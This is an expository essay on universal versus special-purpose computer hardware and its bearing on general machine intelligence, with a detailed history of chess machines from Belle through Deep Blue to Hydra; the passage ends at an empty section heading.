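# Whether specialised hardware limits or enables general machine intelligence

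## Universal and special-purpose machines

Computer hardware ranges from circuits that do a single job to processors that can run any program. A special-purpose machine has circuits that suit one task or a narrow family of tasks. The chip in a bitcoin-mining machine, for example, can only compute one mathematical function over and over. A universal processor, such as the central processing unit (CPU) of a laptop, runs any program reasonably well. It can run a web browser, a spreadsheet or a chess game because each is just a different list of instructions in memory.

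Research in artificial intelligence (AI) has relied on both universal and special-purpose machines. Engineers have built chips for chess and computers for a single programming language, and today's language models run mostly on chips that are especially good at multiplying tables of numbers. Researchers disagree about whether such hardware helps or hinders progress towards general machine intelligence, which here means competence across many kinds of task, including ones the builders did not plan for. Much of the disagreement is about what a universal machine is and what a machine gives up by being universal.

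### What universality means

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing described a digital computer as having three parts. A store holds information, an executive unit performs simple operations such as adding two numbers, and a control ensures that the unit carries out its instructions in the right order. The store also holds these instructions as information, so the machine can be given a new job by changing them, without changing the circuits.

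Turing then considered machines that jump between a finite number of distinct states. One example was a wheel that clicks round through three positions, unless a lever holds it still, and lights a lamp in one of them. A short table describes the wheel completely by listing the next position and the state of the lamp for each position and lever setting. A digital computer can store that table, look up the entry at each step, and so reproduce the wheel's behaviour exactly. The same method works for machines with vastly more states, including other digital computers. Turing therefore concluded that, "considerations of speed apart, it is unnecessary to design various new machines" for different computing jobs, because one computer can do them all with enough storage and a suitable program for each.

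In practice, a computer can imitate only machines that fit in its storage, which was about 165,000 binary digits (roughly 20 kilobytes) for the Manchester computer that Turing had in mind. In theory, the Church–Turing thesis holds that an idealised computer with unlimited memory can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The thesis cannot be proved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, because it links a formal concept to an intuition, but nobody has found a counterexample. Universality is also not hard to achieve. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, by the essayist Gwern, lists systems that unexpectedly turned out to be able to run any program.

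Specialised circuits cannot compute anything that a universal computer could not compute in principle, but they change the speed, energy use and cost of computation. Specialisation can also remove abilities. A chess chip, for example, cannot process a payroll. Designers therefore usually make a specialised chip an accelerator, which does the heavy calculation while a universal processor controls it and handles everything else.

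Turing could ignore speed because his argument was about what machines can compute in principle. People who build AI systems have to consider it, because a calculation that takes a month on one machine would take about 83 years on a machine a thousand times slower, which is too long to be practical.

### Where a special circuit saves time and energy

Early computer designers gave up parallel operation to gain universality. The operators of ENIAC, an American computer of 1946, set up each calculation by plugging arithmetic units together by hand, and many units could work at once. Kelly (2025), in *The stored program concept and the Turing Tax*, describes the great simplification as plugging the units together permanently into a machine that fetches instructions from memory and executes them. Any calculation then needed only the right list of instructions, but the machine executed them one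 at a time. This sort of overhead is called a "Turing tax", meaning the extra time, money or energy that a general-purpose device needs to do the work of a special-purpose one.

A universal processor does extra work even for a single addition. It fetches the add instruction, decodes it, reads the two numbers from a small set of storage cells called registers, and sends them to an arithmetic unit that also contains circuits for other operations, such as subtraction and multiplication. Meanwhile it keeps track of which instruction comes next, often predicting it and discarding work when the prediction is wrong. A circuit built only for this addition needs just an adder, and Kelly remarks that it has a piece of wire where the processor has registers.

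*Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article by designers of several such chips, gives figures for the difference. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 63 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). Executing the complete add instruction on a mobile processor of the same manufacturing generation takes over 250,000 femtojoules, roughly 4,000 times as much.

The article's main example is Darwin, an accelerator that compares gene sequences by repeating a short core calculation many billions of times. Each repetition took about 37 clock cycles and 81 nanojoules on an Intel server CPU. On Darwin it takes one cycle and 3.1 picojoules, about 26,000 times less energy, even though the Intel chip came from a much newer manufacturing process. Darwin's calculating units are tiny because they have no circuitry for handling instructions, so 4,096 of them fit side by side.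 Running them in parallel multiplies the speed by 4,034, which, combined with the 37-fold gain from specialisation, makes the core calculation about 150,000 times faster.

Memory then becomes the obstacle. Darwin uses 2.8 of its 3.1 picojoules to store a single 4-bit record and 0.3 for the arithmetic, even with a small memory right beside each unit. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 4 picojoules at best, compared with 0.05 from a small memory on the same chip. Shortening data paths can therefore save more energy than speeding up arithmetic. So can lowering precision, which means representing each number with fewer bits. The arithmetic is less exact but uses less energy, and there is less data to move. EIE, an accelerator for neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting large collections of numbers called weights), replaces each 32-bit weight with a 4-bit code, one-eighth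 the size.

Gains on this scale rarely come from moving an existing program onto a new chip. Darwin's designers calculated that their hardware would have run the usual method of matching genes only four or five times faster, because that method spends most of its time searching memory for promising candidates. They switched to an algorithm that was wasteful on a CPU but the best one available for their hardware. It filters candidates far less carefully and compares 560 times as many of them, yet Darwin still finishes more than 200 times faster.

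A task benefits from specialised hardware when many of its calculations can run at the same time, the calculations are stable and follow a regular pattern, each one needs few memory accesses, and low precision is enough. A program that accesses memory unpredictably and branches at every step gains little from a specialised circuit.

Neural networks are close to the ideal workload for specialised hardware, except in their use of memory. *SPAD* (2025) notes that operations such as matrix multiplication, which multiplies tables of numbers, dominate the running of language models. A chip can calculate the entries of the resulting table separately, in an order its designers know in advance, and the numbers can be approximate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, point out that a language model fetches its weights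 from memory again for every fragment of text it produces, and does only about one operation per piece of data fetched.

A chip can also avoid most of the Turing tax and remain programmable. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a highly parallel chip, first made for graphics and now the most common AI accelerator. Nvidia's V100 GPU has an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, so 128 operations share the overhead of a single instruction. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* estimates that 77% of that instruction's energy goes into arithmetic. A dedicated chip could save at most the other 23% of the energy on this step, though it might save more by moving data less, and it would not need the GPU's other circuits.

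### Levels of specialisation

Designers can fit a specialised chip's circuits to something as broad as a programming language or as particular as one finished AI model. The table gives an example of each level of specialisation and shows what can still be changed after the chip is made.

| Level | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine | How the machine plays chess, within limits |
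| Programming language | Lisp machines, workstations for programs in the language Lisp | The program |
| Arithmetic operation | Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), for matrix multiplication | The neural network's design and its weights |
| Model architecture | Etched's Sohu, for the transformer, the network design behind most current language models | The weights |
| Single model | Taalas's HC1, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B built in | The input |

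Other chips load a model as data, but the HC1, in the last row, has its model built into the hardware. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the model as "cast into silicon". The rows are not strictly ordered from versatile to limited. A Lisp machine is a universal computer, since Lisp can express any program, and its circuits only make one style of program fast. The HC1 is far more rigid than a TPU, but what it can do for its users depends on what its built-in Llama model can do.

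### Moravec's trade-off

In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for the task. But if the task changes, "as it usually does in research", the owner can reprogram a universal machine but has to replace a specialised one.

A tenfold advantage is a poor guide to any particular case. By Moravec's own figures, Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a computer executing 3 trillion instructions a second, while its general-purpose processors managed about a billion, a ratio of 3,000 to one. Darwin's energy advantage was 26,000 to one. For the core step of matrix multiplication on the V100, the ratio is only about 1.3 to one, because so much of the instruction's energy already goes into arithmetic. The advantage of specialised hardware depends on the task and on how far the makers of universal or nearly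 universal chips have already adapted them to it.

The other side of the trade-off, the difficulty of change, is harder to quantify, but Moravec had experience of it. He replied to the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, by recalling decades of robotics projects that tried to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. The hardware and its software took about five years to get working well, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

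Moravec had also tried to fit a robot-mapping program onto the CM-2, a machine with 4,096 tiny processors linked in a grid. The program had to line up two different grids repeatedly, and the processors spent their time waiting for one another's data. After half a dozen attempts, it ran at an effective 40 million instructions a second, twice the speed of his desktop computer. The CM-2 was fully programmable and specialised only in how its processors communicated, but for this program that specialisation wasted nearly all of its computing power.

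This is one researcher's memory of one program, from a period when ordinary computers were improving very fast. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the exchange, agreed that special hardware had generally been more trouble than it was worth, but doubted that this would always be true. When Moravec observed that ordinary software was replacing special chips in telephone modems, Clemmensen answered that the newer, faster modems needed special chips again. On this view, universal processors keep taking over tasks that once needed specialised hardware, while new, harder tasks come to need it.

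Choosing an AI chip now involves much the same trade-off. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends GPUs for flexible training, in which developers fit a model's weights to data. For inference, which means running the finished model, it favours TPUs and other custom chips if the volume is high and the work is stable. It lists inflexibility as the main drawback of these custom chips.

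### General hardware and general programs

Moravec expected machines to begin matching people in more common skills once general-purpose computers had surpassed Deep Blue's specialised strength. Language models now have many of those skills, but they run mainly on GPUs and TPUs. The prediction tied the breadth of a machine's abilities to the breadth of its hardware, but a machine can have one without the other. Hardware is general if it runs many kinds of program well, and a program is general if it copes with many kinds of task. Payroll software on an office computer is a narrow program on a universal processor, whereas a language model on a TPU is a broad program on a chip poorly suited to ordinary office computing.

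Liu and colleagues propose the extreme case of specialised hardware, a chip with one language model permanently wired in. They argue that as models become more general, universality can come from the model instead of the hardware and ordinary software, so a completely rigid chip can still serve for general tasks. The argument is sound as long as the model remains good enough to be worth keeping, but it covers only running a model. Such a chip could not have helped to develop the model in the first place, because the developers had to train it, and try out designs that failed, on hardware they could reprogram.

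General machine intelligence is a property of a program running on a machine, not of the chip. It comes in degrees, and it implies nothing about whether the machine is conscious or thinks like a human. The ability to handle unplanned tasks matters more than the number of tasks a machine can do. A machine with separate circuits for fifty games would not count as general if it could not play a fifty-first.

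Turing asked whether a particular computer could pass for a person in conversation if engineers gave it enough storage, enough speed and an appropriate program. Specialised hardware supplies speed, but its effect on the search for the program is less clear. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, calls this effect double-edged. Researchers concentrate on the approaches that existing chips run well, which speeds up those approaches, but they may neglect good ideas for years because the chips run them badly. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, named this effect the hardware lottery.

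Specialised hardware should be compared with what the same money and effort would have achieved if spent on universal processors. Programs with general competence might have arrived earlier or later that way, and they might have been too expensive for anyone to run. The answer may differ between a chess chip and a matrix multiplier, and a chip that makes a known program cheaper to run may be useless for finding a better one.

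## Deep Blue and the chess machines before it

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. An ordinary IBM supercomputer controlled the machine, but 480 special-purpose chess chips supplied most of its computing power. Engineers had been building special-purpose chess machines since the 1970s, and Deep Blue's designers described theirs in enough detail to make it fairly clear what they gained and gave up by building circuits for a single game.

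### How a computer chooses a chess move

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out the basic design of a chess program in 1949. The program generates every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each of those moves, and so on, producing a tree of future positions. Each level of the tree is a ply, or one move by one player. An evaluation function scores the positions at the ends of the branches, usually in hundredths of a pawn, by how good they are for the computer.

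The program then works backwards from these scores using the minimax rule. A position where the computer moves next gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it, and a position where the opponent moves next gets the lowest, since a good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the computer. The computer plays the move that leads to the position with the highest score.

Chess has far too many possible games for a computer to follow every branch to the end, where the evaluation function would only have to tell wins, draws and losses apart. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) put the number at 10<sup>120</sup> in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. A typical position offers about 38 moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38. The program therefore has to stop after a certain number of plies and rely on the evaluation function's estimate.

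Alpha-beta pruning cuts the growth from 38 to about six per ply without changing the result. Suppose the computer has found a safe move and is considering another that leaves its queen undefended. Once the search finds that the opponent can take the queen, the program can reject the move without examining the other replies. The program can search about twice as deep for the same effort if it tries the best moves first, but it saves nothing if it tries the worst moves first. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, estimated in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that the machine examined close to 40 billion positions for each move. Without pruning, the same search could have taken up to 40 billion times as long.

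A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position when the last ply falls in the middle of an exchange. It may count a knight as won when the opponent is about to take one back. Nearly all programs therefore add a quiescence search, which follows sequences of captures until the position is quiet enough to score. According to Hsu, this makes the search two to four times larger but improves play as much as four more plies of ordinary search, which could make the search a thousand times larger. Programs spend at least half their time on quiescence search, so a chess machine has to generate captures very quickly.

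Early researchers disagreed about whether programs should reason about chess as people do or use whatever methods suited a computer. In the 1970s the second view gained ground because deeper search reliably produced better play. Each extra ply added about 200 points to a program's rating, on a scale where an average tournament player has about 1500, a national master 2200 and Kasparov, at his best, just over 2800. Searching one ply deeper required a computer about six times faster. Chess was therefore unusually well suited to special hardware, because the calculation was simple and repetitive and designers could predict how much extra speed would improve play.

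### From Belle to Deep Thought

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, the best-known of the early special-purpose chess machines. Thompson began with a software-only chess program. According to Bell Labs' *Ken, Unix, and Games*, he first added hardware to generate moves, then moved position evaluation and parts of the search into circuits. The software version examined about 200 positions a second and the finished machine about 160,000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

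Belle became the first computer to play at the level of a national master. In 1982 the $17,000 machine beat Cray Blitz, a program running on a $10 million supercomputer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. A general-purpose computer could match Belle's speed, but it cost several hundred times as much.

Thompson also measured the value of speed by playing versions of Belle with different search depths against one another. The gain of 200 points per ply held at shallow depths but seemed to shrink after eight plies. If this had been true of chess machines in general, there would have been little point in building faster ones. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, reported that the gain did not shrink as expected when faster machines arrived. They suggested that Belle had not been suited to deeper searches, which may need different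 chess knowledge in the evaluation function.

At Carnegie Mellon University, Carl Ebeling built Hitech, which generated moves with 64 chips, one for each square of the board. It searched about 120,000 positions a second, while Cray Blitz, which ran on a borrowed supercomputer, searched 100,000. The two tied for first place in the 1986 World Computer Chess Championship, and Cray Blitz took the title because it had beaten Hitech in the last round. At this point, a general-purpose supercomputer could still match a special-purpose chess machine.

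Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, put the whole move generator on one chip. It had 35,925 transistors, took six months to design and could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips. Hsu and three other students used it to build a machine called ChipTest, with parts worth no more than $1,000. They had seven weeks before their first tournament, so Hsu left castling and repeated positions out of the search hardware and had them handled by a program on the host computer, which searched the first few plies. The team kept this design in all its later machines, using flexible software to search the top of the tree and rigid circuits to search the bottom.

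ChipTest won every game at the 1987 North American championship. By then it was searching 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second, and more selectively than its rivals. When it found only one good reply in a position, it looked further ahead along that line, a technique Hsu named singular extension. Its successor, Deep Thought, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988 and performed at grandmaster level over 25 consecutive games that year.

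| Machine | Period | Hardware for chess | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | Around 1980 | Custom circuit boards | 160,000 |
| Cray Blitz | Mid-1980s | None (Cray supercomputer) | 100,000 |
| Hitech | Mid-1980s | 64 chips for generating moves | 120,000 |
| ChipTest | 1986–87 | Single-chip move generator | 400,000–500,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988–91 | Two chess processors | 700,000–750,000 |
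| Deep Thought 2 | 1991–95 | 14 chess processors, at most 24 | 3–5 million |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 480 complete chess chips | About 200 million |

Published speeds for the older machines do not always measure the same thing. The Computer History Museum's *Hitech chess machine* gives Hitech's speed as 200,000 moves a second, which fits the speed of its move generator. The figure of 120,000 in the table counts positions searched.

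Kasparov easily won both games of an exhibition match against an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought in 1989. The builders, three of whom had moved to IBM, used this defeat to work out how fast the next machine would have to be. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's, and they allowed another 200 because he could prepare by studying the machine's earlier games. At 200 points per ply, 550 points meant searching about three plies deeper. Each extra ply required six times the speed, so the search speed had to rise from 700,000 positions a second to roughly 150 million (6 × 6 × 6 times as many).

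This estimate was close to the speed at which a machine eventually won, but it made the link between speed and playing strength look too simple. In 1990 the team thought that a machine examining a billion positions a second would play at a rating of about 3400 and might beat Kasparov by 1992. By the same reasoning, a machine examining 200 million positions a second should have played at about 3200. Deep Blue's rating for the 1997 match was about 2875. Hsu did not take that rating very seriously because it was based on six games, but it does not support the idea that speed alone would have made the machine much stronger than the champion.

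### Inside the Deep Blue chip

The chips in the Deep Thought machines only generated moves, and other circuits scored the positions. Deep Blue's chip contained a complete chess machine, with a move generator, an evaluation function and a search controller. It had about 1.5 million transistors and used about one watt. It needed an average of ten clock cycles per position, and each cycle took 40 to 50 billionths of a second, so it could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

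The move generator was an 8 × 8 array of small circuits, one for each square of the chessboard. The wiring between them followed the moves of the chess pieces. To find a move for one side, the generator sent signals from each of that side's pieces to the squares the piece attacked. Signals from bishops, rooks and queens passed through empty squares and stopped at the first piece in their way. Every enemy piece that received a signal was a candidate for capture, and a priority network picked the most valuable.

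The victim's square then sent signals in every direction from which a piece could attack it. Any piece of the right type that received a signal was a possible attacker, and the network picked the least valuable one. The first move generated might therefore be a pawn capturing a queen. Such captures are often the best moves, so the circuit also produced the move ordering that alpha-beta pruning depends on.

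The array implicitly worked out every move to produce one. This would be wasteful in software, which would have to go through the squares in turn, but the circuits handled all the squares at once and lost no time. Hsu found other cases in which an algorithm usually considered worse was better in hardware. A program normally checks whether a position has occurred before by looking it up in a table, which takes the same time however many positions the table holds. Deep Blue's chip compared the position with each of the last 32, a method that programmers would consider inferior. Each comparison added only the delay of a few logic gates, and the chip could also detect that a repetition was about to happen, which ordinary lookup tables do not show.

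Position scoring took up more of the chip than anything else. A fully parallel version would not have fitted, so Hsu split the scoring into two parts. The fast evaluation took one cycle and scored the features that affect the total most, such as the value of each piece on its square or a pawn that the enemy king can no longer catch. The slow evaluation took 11 cycles to scan the board one column at a time, and scored subtler features such as king safety, weak pawns and trapped pieces.

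Deep Blue's chip could often skip the slow evaluation. If a player had lost a queen for nothing, the finer details of the pawns could not make up for it, so the chip could return a score immediately. A search that examines every move reaches many such positions because it follows up bad moves as well as good ones. At the depths Deep Blue used in practice, only about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation.

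Hsu also simplified the search controller. Standard alpha-beta search keeps a pair of limits for each level of the tree and updates them during the search. The chip did not need memory for these limits because it tested only whether a position was better or worse than one given value, which is enough to reject most moves. If a move turned out better than the best move found so far, the machine might have to search it again to find its exact score, but this happened rarely enough that the method was about as efficient as the standard one.

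### The division between software and chips

Deep Blue in 1997 had 30 IBM workstation processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, connected by a fast network. In a search 12 plies deep, one processor searched the first four plies and produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then shared these positions and searched four more plies in software, producing about a million. The chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search.

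Software therefore controlled two-thirds of the depth but handled less than 1% of the positions. If four plies multiply the positions by a thousand, nearly all of them lie in the last four plies. The software could spend a long time on each position near the top of the tree without slowing the whole machine down. In the 1997 match, this let it follow lines of forced moves to about 40 plies, while the ordinary search stopped at around 12.

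The designers also wanted to extend the search in this way inside the chips, and some of their experiments suggested that this would have made the machine significantly stronger. They left it out because they were short of time and could not correct a mistake once the chips were made. The general-purpose processors were slow at chess, but the team could still try out ideas on them.

### How fast the machine was

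Published figures for Deep Blue's speed range from 126 million to a billion positions a second. The highest is a theoretical peak, based on 480 chips each searching 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The sustained speed was about 200 million, because the software could not keep all the chips busy. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) gave an average of 126 million for the longer searches in the match. Positions full of forced moves were slower to search than quiet ones. Hsu thought better software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team preferred to spend its time on chess knowledge.

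Hsu estimated that a general-purpose processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to process one position. By that estimate, a single chip handling 2 to 2.5 million positions a second did the work of a computer executing 80 to 100 billion instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used a similar calculation for the whole machine. He multiplied its 200 million positions a second by the roughly 16,000 instructions that ordinary chess programs used for each position, which gave about 3 trillion instructions a second. The machine's builders had earlier made a far lower estimate, with Hsu and colleagues assuming 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position in 1995.

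| Basis of the estimate | Instructions per position | Positions per second | Equivalent instructions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, peak speed | 40,000 | 1 billion | 40 trillion |
| Hsu, sustained speed | 40,000 | 200 million | 8 trillion |
| Hsu's instruction count, match average | 40,000 | 126 million | 5 trillion |
| Moravec | 16,000 | 200 million | 3.2 trillion |
| 1995 instruction count, sustained speed | 2,000–3,000 | 200 million | 0.4–0.6 trillion |

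The results differ by a factor of up to a hundred for the same machine. Some of the difference comes from whether the estimate uses peak speed or speed in actual play, but the number of instructions matters just as much. Hsu's figure counts the instructions needed to reproduce everything the chip did, including an evaluation function that Hsu thought was probably more complicated than any in the published literature. Moravec's figure describes ordinary programs, which left out whatever was too slow on an ordinary computer. An "equivalent" speed of this kind measures how much computation it takes to imitate a circuit, not how much good chess requires.

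In early 1997, a hardware fault during testing slowed a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial chess program on a personal computer. The chip still won all ten of its games against two of the leading commercial programs. Since it was searching no faster than they were, its advantage must have come largely from how well it searched and judged positions. Hsu warned against reading too much into such results, because the chips kept exploiting the same weaknesses in their opponents. Even so, the circuits had made a rich evaluation function fast enough to use, a benefit that a count of positions searched doesn't measure.

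For any task other than chess, Deep Blue was an ordinary supercomputer of moderate size. TOP500's *SP P2SC 120 MHz* records that its general-purpose processors reached 11.38 billion arithmetic operations a second on Linpack, a standard test that involves solving a large set of linear equations. That ranked Deep Blue 259th among the world's supercomputers in June 1997. The chess chips played no part in the test because they could not do the calculation.

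The Linpack score also casts doubt on Moravec's figure of a billion instructions a second for Deep Blue's general-purpose power. A machine that performs 11 billion arithmetic operations a second must execute several billion instructions a second, even if some instructions do two operations at once. The ratio between Deep Blue's speed at chess and its speed at everything else was therefore probably closer to several hundred to one than to 3,000 to one. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page on the company's history, presents 11.38 billion operations a second as the speed at which the machine evaluated its 200 million positions. That would leave about 57 operations for each position, far too few for the work the chips did.

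### What the team could no longer change

Hsu's priority for the Deep Blue chip was to put as much chess knowledge as possible on it and to let software adjust that knowledge, rather than to maximise speed. A newer manufacturing process and a new design could have made the chip more than ten times as fast, at about 30 million positions a second, but Hsu judged the risk too great in the time available.

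Strong players beat computers by playing to their weaknesses. In 1984 the international master David Levy won 4–0 against Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, by steering the games towards its known weaknesses. Kasparov did much the same to the first version of Deep Blue in February 1996, winning the last two games after the first four had left the score level. A chess machine repeats its mistakes until somebody corrects it, so a person who learns from one game to the next can take advantage of them.

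Deep Blue's makers could correct some mistakes quickly. The chip scored over 8,000 features of a position, according to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, and software could change the weight of each one. The team changed weights between games in 1997. If the machine overvalued an open line for its rooks, for example, the team could reduce that weight before the next game. But adding a feature that the designers had not thought of required new circuits, and therefore a new chip.

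This had already caused difficulty in Deep Thought 2, whose hardware did not account for "bishops of opposite color", where each player has one bishop left, one moving on light squares and the other on dark. The two bishops can never attack each other, and such endings are often drawn even when one side is a pawn or two ahead. The team had to patch the omission in software. This was less effective than a circuit would have been, because the machine scores positions at the ends of the branches, where the chips work without the software. The team built the feature into the next chip.

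To keep the Deep Blue chip adaptable, Hsu gave it a connection for an external field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a circuit that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The FPGA could in principle have recognised a new feature of a chess position and passed the information to the chip, but the team did not use it in the 1997 match.

IBM revised the Deep Blue chip between the 1996 and 1997 matches. Unlike its predecessor, the new version could detect repeated positions. It could also generate attacking moves, which let the hardware discard irrelevant moves near the end of the search. The original chip had taken more than three years to design. Adding a rule about repetition to a program on an ordinary computer would have been a small job.

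These drawbacks were tolerable because the rules of chess did not change, the team had one opponent to prepare for, and IBM was willing to pay for years of work on a single match. Hsu expected that the same skills could produce a machine for shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess, but thought that Go might remain out of reach for some time. The engineers' experience would carry over but the chips would not, because the moves of chess were wired into them. IBM credits Deep Blue with advances in drug research, financial modelling and the analysis of large databases. Any such benefit must have come from the parallel supercomputer and what the company learned from programming it.

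### What people concluded in 1997

Kasparov said that Deep Blue showed signs of an "alien intelligence". Its builders had been more modest from the start. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues wrote that a match against the champion would show whether the combined work of generations of mathematicians and engineers could outdo one exceptionally talented person, not whether machines can think.

Ford and Hayes (1997), in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, defended Deep Blue as a tool against critics who complained that chess was too narrow to reveal much about intelligence and that the machine did not think like a person. They replied that nobody criticises a cheese grater because it cannot make omelettes. In their view, AI should extend human abilities as a steam shovel extends human strength, and a tool that worked just as people do would be of little use. They suggested seeing the match as Kasparov against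 a man who knew little chess but had a remarkably good instrument.

They rejected the claim that Deep Blue lacked intelligence. If a dog were the second-best chess player in the world, they argued, everyone would call it a very clever dog, even if it could not hold a conversation. They also thought Deep Blue's methods were less alien than they looked, because human players look ahead and judge positions too. Deep Blue did these things so fast that it could manage without the other skills Kasparov relied on, such as recognising meaningful patterns.

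This is a good answer to the complaint that Deep Blue failed because it could only play chess, but it offers little to anyone hoping for general machine intelligence. A clever dog would presumably be clever at other things, whereas Ford and Hayes themselves compared Deep Blue to a scientific calculator, highly optimised for one purpose.

Moravec was more interested in the amount of computing than in the method. He had estimated the human brain's computing power from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. Deep Blue's 3 trillion was about one-thirtieth of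 this. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to a game as unnatural as chess, and took the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue as support for the estimate.

The argument only weakly supports the figure of 100 trillion. Nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain worked on chess, so almost any fraction below one could have seemed plausible. Hsu's instruction count at the sustained speed gives about one-twelfth, the builders' 1995 count gives about one two-hundredth, and either would have fit the argument.

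Moravec's other use of chess is more persuasive. By his account, most AI researchers between 1960 and 1990 worked on computers that executed about a million instructions a second, because budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. Chess was a rare exception because the publicity was so valuable that IBM, AT&T, Cray and other companies gave chess programmers their best machines or paid for special ones. Over forty years, the best programs went from hopeless to world champion with a few good ideas and a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. If other areas of AI were also short of computing power, chess hardware showed early what ordinary computers would later make possible. But speed matters unusually much in chess, so the success of chess programs could not show that it would matter as much in other tasks.

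John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, drew nearly the opposite lesson in *AI as Sport* (1997), a review for the journal *Science*. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

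McCarthy named three habits of human players that chess programs did not use. People consider only a few promising moves, and they quickly dismiss a move if it resembles one that has failed in a similar position. They also divide the board into regions, think about each separately, then consider how the regions affect one another. Early programs had used the first two methods, but programmers dropped them as faster computers made it possible to examine everything. McCarthy illustrated the third with chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but a program that treated the whole board as one problem could no longer search deeply. Go already presented this difficulty, and Go programs were weak.

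McCarthy's complaint applies only partly to special-purpose hardware. As he noted, programmers stopped discarding unpromising moves in about 1969. Chess programs still ran on universal computers then. Fast search was already winning before anyone built a chess chip, and the chips increased its lead. Deep Blue was also more selective than McCarthy's description suggests. It extended promising lines in software and discarded some moves in hardware. Its builders had concluded from Deep Thought 2 that a deeper search should be more selective. McCarthy added a footnote acknowledging that Deep Blue did some pruning deep in the tree.

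McCarthy and Moravec also seem to disagree wildly about how the machine's computing compared with a human's. McCarthy wrote that computers needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to play at this level, whereas Moravec estimated Deep Blue's computing power at a small fraction of a human brain's. They were probably counting different things. A person consciously considers very few positions, while Deep Blue examined 200 million a second, but Moravec included the unconscious work a brain does to choose those few. Without knowing how the brain does that work, neither could say how much of Deep Blue's searching was wasted.

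McCarthy claimed that champion-level chess was possible with enormously less computation than Deep Blue used, a claim that later programs could test. To encourage people to find out how to do it, he proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical personal computers.

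## Chess after Deep Blue

In 1999 Hsu expected that a new chess chip might let a desktop computer, or even a laptop, beat the world champion. Another team then built a chess machine with special circuits, and for a while it was probably the strongest player in the world. In 2006 an ordinary computer beat the world champion without a chess chip.

### Hydra

The PAL Group, a company from Abu Dhabi, sponsored Hydra, which played its first tournament in 2004 and its last game in 2006. Hydra divided the work much as Deep Blue had. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Hydra*, a cluster of PCs searched the upper part of the tree and left the last three plies, the quiescence search and all position scoring to FPGAs. Hydra's designers could therefore add chess knowledge without slowing the search, as Hsu had, and could also reconfigure the circuits afterwards.

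This proved useful in August 2004, during a match against Shredder, a champion program running on a four-processor server. Hydra spoiled a good position because its scoring rule for bishops of opposite colours was faulty. Two days later, ChessBase's *All about the Hydra chess project* (2004) reported that Hydra's programmer, Chrilly Donninger, had already fixed the rule. Deep Thought 2 had lacked such a rule, and IBM's team had needed a new chip to add one.

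In June 2005 a 32-processor Hydra beat Michael Adams, then the world's seventh-ranked player, by 5½ to ½. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) collected experts' reactions. The statistician Jeff Sonas calculated that Hydra had performed at a rating of about 2850, against 2806 for Deep Blue in 1997 by the same method. The grandmaster John Nunn had been more impressed by an event in Bilbao the year before, where Fritz, a commercial program running on a laptop from a local department store, matched Hydra's score of 3½ points out of 4.

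The four games suggest that special hardware no longer made much difference against human opponents, though they are too few to show that the laptop was as strong as the cluster. The chess writer Mig Greengard saw nothing in Hydra's games against Adams that strong software could not have played, and noted that people using laptops had beaten Hydra in tournaments that allowed computer help. The sponsors later ended the project, and Hydra's team began work on a program for ordinary multiprocessor computers. The programmable chips had possible uses outside chess, as Hydra's project manager had hoped to sell similar clusters for matching fingerprints and DNA.

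### Deep Fritz and selective search

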